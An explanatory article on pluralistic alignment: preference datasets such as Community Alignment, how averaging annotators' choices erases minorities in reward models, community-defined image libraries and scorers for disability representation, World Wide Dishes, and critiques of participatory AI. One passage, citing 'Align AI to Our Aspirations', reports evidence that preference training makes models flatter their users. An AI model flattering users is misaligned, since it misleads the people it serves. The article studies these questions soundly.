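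Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with an answer that stressed security rose from 30% to 53%.

They then tested whether models learned more from varied answers. They generated both ordinary answers and, using the new method, varied ones to questions from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset. A program based on GPT-4o picked whichever answer better expressed a given value, such as tradition. Llama models fine-tuned on choices between ordinary answers expressed the value hardly more than before, even when the answers came from 21 different models. When the models were fine-tuned on choices between varied answers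 from a single model, they beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

This is good evidence that the options limit what a model can learn, but weaker evidence that people would like the result, because the same program made the choices and judged the outcome.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used the new method to build Community Alignment. The table compares it with PRISM and HH, an earlier dataset from Anthropic.

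| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Typical (median) comparisons per annotator | unknown | 19 | 67 |

In HH, 115 people made an average of almost 1,500 comparisons each. Community Alignment divides the work among more people, in the same five countries as the survey. At least ten people compared the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how their opinions differ. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues also selected a subset of 2,215 annotators, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country.

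Despite its name, the dataset gives communities limited control. Meta hired the annotators through a data-labelling platform and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. They wrote many of the questions, but Llama wrote all the answers, so they could choose only among one model's ideas of diverse values. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that annotators marked only their favourite of the four answers, so how they would have ranked the other three is unknown. The original paper does not report training a model on the finished dataset, so it does not show that these annotators' choices reduce bias.

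### How averaging erases a minority

Suppose that someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Of 100 annotators, 70 prefer a secular reply and 30 prefer a religious one. Developers commonly use such choices to train a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score. For each choice, the training program calculates

loss = −log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer)

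where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference into a probability. The average loss is lowest when that probability matches the annotators' choices, at 70%. This happens when the secular reply scores log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, more than the religious one.

So far the reward model reflects the split fairly well. But the developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, and the secular reply always scores higher. Unless something limits this training, the chatbot will give the secular reply to nearly everyone, and a 70:30 split in opinion will become close to 100:0 in output. Researchers call this preference collapse. Collecting more choices from the same two groups wouldn't prevent it, because that would only measure the 0.85 gap in scores more precisely.

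Simple choices also hide how much people care. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that methods designed for diverse preferences still generally assume that all preferences are equally strong. Suppose instead that the annotators rate three replies out of ten:

| Reply | Rating from the 70 | Rating from the 30 | Average | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 9 | 2 | 6.9 | 2 |
| Religious | 3 | 9 | 4.8 | 3 |
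| Mentions both sources of comfort | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

A developer who maximises the average score picks the secular reply, while one who wants to protect whichever group fares worse picks the reply that mentions both. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects this choice to an old dispute in political philosophy between maximising total welfare and protecting minorities. More data cannot settle that dispute. A chatbot that gave each group its favourite reply would score 9 with everyone, but it would have to identify which group each user belonged to.

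### One shared standard or several

*Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) argues for using several standards, because a single one marginalises minority views and makes a model's output less diverse. Since a separate model for every person is impractical, the paper proposes compressing everyone's preferences into a small set of reward models that preserves as much of their variety as possible. Some views will still be lost, so someone has to define what counts as a faithful summary.

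Developers could form the groups by demographic traits or by patterns in people's choices, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). Demographic traits look like a poor guide because Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement within each country. A single Indian or American standard would repeat the averaging problem on a smaller scale. Developers could instead estimate each user's preferences from a handful of their choices.

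*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models predicting how individual annotators will judge a text were more accurate for people who tended to agree with other annotators. Having more examples from a person was not significantly associated with better predictions. Personalisation may therefore work worst for people with unusual opinions, even though they are the people a shared standard neglects.

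Supporters of a shared standard doubt that a chatbot should satisfy every preference it can detect. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) accepts the criticism of averaging people's preferences but argues that developers should first set a non-negotiable floor. It acknowledges that this would rule out a vast range of preferences people hold. It also cites evidence that training on people's choices makes models flatter their users. A chatbot that adapts to each person could make this worse.

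Some of the disagreement may not reflect values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often choose an answer without having a settled opinion, or understand the same question differently. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. It would be pointless to build a separate standard around careless answers. But filtering annotators also changes whose opinions count, and a thoughtful person might look inconsistent because the question is unfamiliar or in their second language.

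*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a compromise that uses many personal standards to reach one decision. The method first learns a few basic reward models and describes each annotator as a weighted mixture of them. A jury of these simulated annotators then judges the chatbot's answers, and its membership can change as opinions do. The jury preserves minority views until it votes, but whether those views ever win depends on the voting rule, which someone outside the jury must choose.

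The two positions are partly compatible. A developer could forbid help with violence everywhere and still let users choose a religious or secular style of condolence. Other cases are harder to classify, such as PALMS's position on alternative medicine, which some people would call a safety rule and others a cultural preference. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report what a model's limits forbid, who set them, and whether they suppress some populations more than others.

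Outsiders cannot find out whose choices shaped most commercial chatbots. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis that found developers of major models had virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds after 2022. It recommends that developers publish each annotator's individual choices, as Community Alignment does, so that others can combine those choices using a different rule.

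## Image libraries defined by the communities they show

A team at Microsoft Research asked disability organisations to define in advance what makes a good picture of their members. People who rate a chatbot's answers, by contrast, can only react to what a model has already written. The team's software, the Community Library Creator, guides an organisation through collecting and describing about 400 photographs. The team then uses the descriptions to test image generators, which draw a picture from a written request called a prompt.

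Image generators often misrepresent people with disabilities. Microsoft's *A new approach to AI data puts communities in charge* reports that they can give people with dwarfism pointed ears, because the web has so many pictures of mythical dwarves. They have also put blindfolds on blind people and drawn braille displays, which are electronic devices with raised pins, as sheets of paper. Other faults are less obvious. *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports on eight focus groups in which 25 people with disabilities found that image generators kept repeating a few reductive types. Many of the people pictured looked sad, lonely or inactive, and their equipment was often more prominent than they were.

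### From ten photographs to 400

For *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) worked with three organisations for three months. Kilimanjaro Blind Trust Africa supports more than 3,000 learners with vision impairments in Kenya. The Short Stature Society of Kenya has over 600 members, and LPA, which represents people with dwarfism in the United States, has over 7,500. Microsoft chose vision impairment and dwarfism because an internal review of images from 662 prompts had found especially many defects in pictures of people with these disabilities. Each organisation signed a contract under which it was paid for its time and agreed to build a library of 400 images and make it public. A project lead at each organisation worked on the library three days a week.

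The leads first chose about ten photographs and explained what made each a good picture of the community. One chose a photograph of two smiling girls in school uniform using digital braille devices, with bulky braille books on the shelves behind them. He wrote that it challenged the belief that educating girls and blind children is pointless. The leads then laid out a mock magazine with a cover and five feature pages, which forced them to decide which themes mattered most. They consulted other members about the result.

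The template for the library suggested five themes, each with four sub-themes of about 20 photographs, or about 400 in total. Some photographs came from members or archives, and the leads took or commissioned others. For every image, the lead wrote why it represented the community well and drew boxes around up to five important people, animals or objects. Most annotators record only what a picture contains, but asking for reasons brought out details that an outsider would miss. For example, a blind shopkeeper arranges her shelves systematically so that she can remember where everything is.

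OpenAI's GPT-4o turned each photograph and its explanation into a prompt. The researchers gave 100 of these prompts per library to three image generators, and the lead rated the roughly 300 resulting pictures from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). One picture was supposed to show a person of short stature at a blackboard. The lead liked the blackboard but rated the picture "bad" because the person looked like a child and the stool had no second step, so she could easily fall. A program that checked only for a stool would have missed both problems.

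The organisations made the final choices, but Thieme and colleagues acknowledge that their template steered how communities defined themselves. All three leads rated their satisfaction with the result 4 out of 5 ("very" satisfied), though Microsoft ran the survey.

### What counts as a good picture

The American lead brought up "separation staring", when people of average height gawk at someone with dwarfism. The researchers asked whether generated pictures might leave this out and show a more accepting world. She was open to the idea but said she would still feel validated if some pictures included the staring, because it was true to life and part of her community's history. Training on a library of hopeful pictures could lead a model to omit discrimination, while training on a strictly realistic one could lead it to always show people with dwarfism being stared at.

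In Kenya, blind people from Nairobi worried that pictures of rural life would reinforce stereotypes, but they saw that leaving such pictures out would marginalise rural members. The lead proposed asking the rural members. The organisers had assumed that blind people didn't farm, but when he travelled to meet the rural members he found many blind farmers, and he added farming as a sub-theme.

A set of 400 photographs cannot cover everyone. The Short Stature Society wanted to reflect 42 tribes with their own clothing and traditions. The American organisation counted about 400 types of dwarfism, so giving each an equal share would have meant about one photograph per type, with no room to vary age, race or setting. Its lead had to decide how to balance common and rare body types.

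Model developers prefer balanced categories, so that no theme dominates training, but the available photographs were not spread evenly across themes. The trust for blind people found only 7 images for "digital economy" and 13 for "farming". A few pictures were enough to show graduation, but showing work took many because jobs vary so much. Even the two dwarfism organisations had different priorities. The American one emphasised family, celebration and friendship, while the Kenyan one emphasised education and professional achievement. They also preferred different names, "people with dwarfism" and "people of short stature".

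The need for consent also left gaps in the libraries. The blind trust's members agreed to leave out photographs that showed strangers. The American lead wanted pictures of children and, to avoid asking guardians for consent, invited adults to donate photographs from their own childhoods, so some of those pictures are decades old.

### Who owns a library

The organisation that built a library owns it and decides who may use it, according to Microsoft. The organisation can remove a photograph if someone later asks. The libraries are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, where each organisation sets its own conditions for access.

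This gives the people shown more control than people in a scraped dataset have, but the contract had already called for the organisations to release their libraries openly. As with Sony's paid face dataset, removing a photograph does not undo what others have done with it. The risk is greater here because the photographs show recognisable people, including children, with a visible disability. Some members asked whether others might use the pictures for bullying, or whether their faces might appear in generated images.

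### An organisation as a proxy

Thieme and colleagues treat each advocacy organisation as a proxy for a community. They argue that an organisation has a defined membership and established ways of settling disputes, so its members, rather than a technology company, can decide whose views count. It can also reach people a researcher would not find, such as blind farmers.

But Microsoft chose the organisations that took part, finding them through its own connections, with an international charity coordinating the approach. An organisation without such contacts, or a rival with different views, could not apply. Thieme and colleagues also note that the balance of power between an organisation and its members varies.

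How widely the leads consulted before building their libraries varied too:

| Organisation | People consulted | Groups the researchers list as absent |
|---|---|---|
| Blind trust, Kenya | 16 young adults living in Nairobi | Rural members, younger children and students |
| Short Stature Society, Kenya | 57 members, mostly women | Elderly members |
| LPA, United States | Board members and committee chairs | LGBTQ members, the inclusion director, the young adults coordinator |

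The blind trust changed its themes most after consulting members, and the American organisation, which had consulted only its own officials, changed them least. Three cases are too few to settle the matter, but officials seem less likely than ordinary members to challenge an organisation's existing message. The blind trust's purpose may also have shaped its library. The trust promotes education and assistive technology, and nearly all the photographs its lead chose for the education theme showed assistive devices in use. A blind people's union or a group of retired people might have chosen different photographs.

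The organisations also include people without the disability. The American one has many members of average height, mostly relatives. The blind trust's lead chose a picture of a technician repairing braille machines to show the work behind inclusion. This may reflect the organisations accurately, but disabled people would not necessarily describe themselves the way an advocacy body describes its community.

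Another Microsoft project avoided proxies. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held workshops with blind and low-vision people in the United Kingdom and with residents of two Indian states. They treated participants as experts in their own experience, not as representatives of everyone who shared their identity. Research team members who belonged to each community chose the objects to discuss, including a guide cane and a Keralan snake boat. The workshops produced scoring rules that a model could apply to new pictures. This approach involves a more modest claim to speak for others, but someone still has to decide which individuals' preferences go into the rules.

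### Turning one person's ratings into a program

The libraries were meant to lay the groundwork for better models. The first measured result came later in 2026, but it concerns judging pictures rather than making them. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes three programs, called Community Scorers, that each predict how the lead of one of the three organisations would rate a picture. The researchers built each scorer by fine-tuning Phi-4, a small Microsoft model that handles images and text, on 70% of that lead's ratings. Training took less than three and a half hours on one graphics processor.

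They tested the scorers on 90 to 120 new pictures per community, made from plainer prompts such as "A blind person cooking", and compared the scores with the same lead's ratings. To see whether the two put the pictures in a similar order, they used Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside:

τ = (pairs of pictures in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 0 means the orders are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. At 0.50, the program ranks two pictures in the same order as the lead 75% of the time. The table compares the Community Scorers with three programs that were not trained on the communities' ratings.

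| Program | Blind trust, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (match between image and prompt) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| LLaVAScore (a model's rating of that match) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 without fine-tuning | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Fine-tuning clearly made Phi-4 better at predicting the leads' ratings. The scorers also beat LLaVAScore, the strongest of the other widely used measures, in all three communities. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although the paper's abstract says that the scorers align significantly better with communities than other widely used measures do.

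The blind trust's scorer was the weakest, agreeing with the lead on only about 61% of pairs, partly because the lead's own judgement varied. When he rated some pictures again six months later, his two sets of ratings agreed at 0.54 on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more. The scorer reached 0.24 on the same measure. The lead lowered several ratings because he noticed faults he had missed, including blindfolds. The researchers see this as a more refined judgement, but it also means that the scorer was trained on some ratings he would no longer give.

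A scorer can also filter a generator's pictures by rejecting those rated below 4, though this doesn't improve the generator itself. Without fine-tuning, Phi-4 passed almost everything. The Community Scorers passed 69% to 90% of the pictures the leads considered good and 20% to 50% of the bad ones. Suppose a generator makes 100 good pictures and 100 bad ones, and a scorer passes 80 of the good and 35 of the bad. The share of good pictures rises from 50% to about 70%, but 20 good pictures are lost.

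The filter is least tested on some of the faults that prompted the project. Before anyone rated the pictures, staff removed most of those with pointed ears or blindfolds, as well as those that left out the disability, to spare the leads distress. This left the scorers with few examples of such faults. According to the paper, the scorers are not validated for detecting extreme harms.

Each scorer also learned from one person. The researchers argue that the leads earned the authority to speak for others by building agreement among members. The blind trust's lead, for example, had consulted more than 50 people on his travels, besides those at the first workshop. However, no other members rated the test pictures, so a high score shows agreement with the lead and not necessarily with the community. The researchers also did not train a scorer on outsiders' ratings for comparison. When Suvarna and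 colleagues made that comparison for toxic language, most of the improvement came from training on labels of any kind, and the same could be true here.

Neither study fine-tuned an image generator on a library. On its *Project Volano* page, Microsoft offers the libraries for training as well as evaluation, and invites other organisations to register their interest. Thieme and colleagues say that researchers still have to work out how best to use the libraries to improve models.

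### World Wide Dishes and its unpaid intermediaries

World Wide Dishes, a collection of dishes and the customs around them, used volunteers instead of contracted organisations. A researcher at the University of Oxford started it and ran it with colleagues from several countries, mostly in Africa. In *The World Wide Recipe*, Magomere, Ishida and colleagues (2024) report 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages. Anyone over 18 could submit a dish from their own culture through a website that worked on slow mobile connections.

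General appeals on social media brought in fewer contributions than one organiser had hoped. Hall, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *The Human Labour of Data Work*, describe how "community ambassadors" instead approached friends, relatives and members of African machine-learning groups. They ran WhatsApp discussions from their personal accounts, which left them no boundary between work and private life. They also held sessions to explain image licences and filled in the form for people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo who could not get online. Contributors could read the consent form but not understand it, so the ambassadors helped write a shorter one.

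There was no money to pay contributors, so some ambassadors hesitated to ask people they knew to work for nothing. Many contributors phoned their mothers or grandmothers to find out how a dish was made. A count of contributors leaves out these relatives, who supplied much of the knowledge. Ten of the eleven people who wrote the paper had been organisers and ambassadors, and the paper draws on their recollections. It describes their work in detail but reports contributors' views only at second hand.

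Recruiting through personal networks brought in dishes from places that web datasets neglect, but coverage was uneven. At one point four people had supplied all 85 Algerian dishes, and one person had supplied all 33 from the Philippines. The Hausa, one of Nigeria's three largest ethnic groups, were under-represented until an ambassador found a Hausa acquaintance to spread the word. The form asked for answers in English, which favoured people with more schooling, even where ambassadors could help translate.

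The organisers deleted photographs whose licence they could not establish, including some that had no replacement online. Of the 372 final images, only 71 were contributors' own uploads. The rest carried open licences, and the organisers found some of these online themselves. The dataset is therefore much stronger as a record of names, ingredients and customs than as a collection of new pictures.

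Magomere and colleagues could not find 462 (60%) of the dishes the volunteers listed in *WorldCuisines*, a larger dataset built from Wikipedia, though differences in spelling probably account for some of these. *WorldCuisines* has ten entries for Italian stuffed pasta but only one for "pottage", illustrated with potato and truffle, where the volunteers listed three distinct Nigerian dishes.

### What image generators made of the dishes

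Magomere and colleagues used the dishes to test three image generators. They chose 30 dishes for each of five African countries and made a separate list for the United States. Reviewers from each country judged the pictures, and the table shows the percentage in which they recognised the correct food.

| Country | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 5.1% | 28.8% | 9.5% |
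| Cameroon | 19.0% | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Kenya | 22.8% | 39.3% | 16.2% |
| Nigeria | 18.0% | 15.6% | 4.4% |
| South Africa | 31.9% | 54.1% | 16.4% |
| United States | 76.9% | 83.2% | 41.6% |

For African dishes they had not learned, the generators tended to produce images of a soup or stew with random vegetables. They also showed food from Cameroon and Nigeria in rough clay bowls, though the volunteers' photographs showed other kinds of tableware. The wrong ingredients are an error about the food. The clay bowls are representational bias, since they make the two countries look stuck in the past, and a generator could keep showing them even after it learned the right ingredients.

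Reviewers called 31.5% of the Nigerian pictures disturbing, compared with 3.1% of the American ones. Some of this difference may be because the Nigerian reviewers were stricter, as they also gave DALL-E 3's pictures much lower marks for clarity (58.9%) than the Cameroonians did (99.6%). The researchers also added dishes to the American list because the volunteers' choices did not cover the country well enough, and the added dishes may have been better known. Neither point is likely to explain why all five African countries did worse than the United States with every generator. All three generators are now several years old, so the figures don't describe current ones.

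Magomere and colleagues also used CLIP to measure how closely the images matched words such as "cheap" and "greasy" or "fancy" and "authentic". CLIP associated food from both Africa and North America with the negative words, although the American reviewers had found few problems. This difference is a reason to keep asking people, but the researchers hope that automatic checks can extend the reviewers' work to more pictures.

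### Artists who trained their own generators

Unlike the other two projects, the Beyond Bias workshops changed what an image generator produced. *Beyond Bias* (Prasad, Singh and Simmons, 2026) describes nine workshops, with more than 200 participants, that the company Gooey.AI and the Goethe-Institut, a German cultural organisation, ran in India and elsewhere. Artists chose sets of images and used them to fine-tune Flux, an existing image generator. The method, LoRA, trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original model unchanged, so people without technical training could fine-tune the model with a simple tool.

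Ordinary image generators produced symmetrical palaces and ornate clothes when asked for a Mughal miniature, a type of detailed painting from the Indian court. Participants felt these images lacked the crowded storytelling and symbolism of the originals. They used their own versions of the generators to make miniatures of women riding bicycles and protesting in New Delhi. Participants at one workshop could also decide whether to make their datasets public for training future models.

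The evidence consists of participants' comments and a few sample images. The study included no blind comparison of pictures made before and after fine-tuning, and the company that makes the tool helped write the paper. A small, well-chosen set of images can plausibly change a generator's style, but only in the fine-tuned version. Someone who asks the original Flux for a Mughal miniature will still get the palace. Participants often remarked that they depended on commercial models whose training data they could not see.

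### When participation gives approval but not control

Critics of participatory AI argue that it often consults people without giving up any power, and that companies can use it to make their products look legitimate. In *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026) review this criticism and follow Tattle, an Indian organisation that tries to do better by building datasets on online abuse with activists, social workers and others who have first-hand experience of it. For one project, 23 contributors wrote prompts in Hindi for a safety test that MLCommons, the organisation behind the Dollar Street dataset, had already divided into 12 hazard categories. They wrote about hate and about sex-related crimes, and chose the second topic together. Yet Tattle was still working out what fair payment would be and what rights contributors should have over the finished dataset.

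Hall and colleagues worry about telling people to "participate or be excluded". Ambassadors recruited volunteers partly by showing them how badly AI systems represented their food. The demonstrations were honest, but they put the burden of fixing the problem on the people the systems had failed, with no promise that any company would use their work. Better data will not undo the colonial history that left African food so poorly documented, and Hall and colleagues think volunteers should know this before they agree to help.

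The Microsoft project addresses part of the criticism. Microsoft paid the organisations, let them choose the themes and wording, and gave them ownership of the results. The American lead said that disabled people were used to others deciding for them, and called the experience "life changing". But Microsoft chose the partners, the size of the library and the rating scale, and in its published accounts it does not commit to changing any image generator. An organisation that can refuse access to its photographs still cannot stop a company from releasing a generator that its own scorer rates badly.
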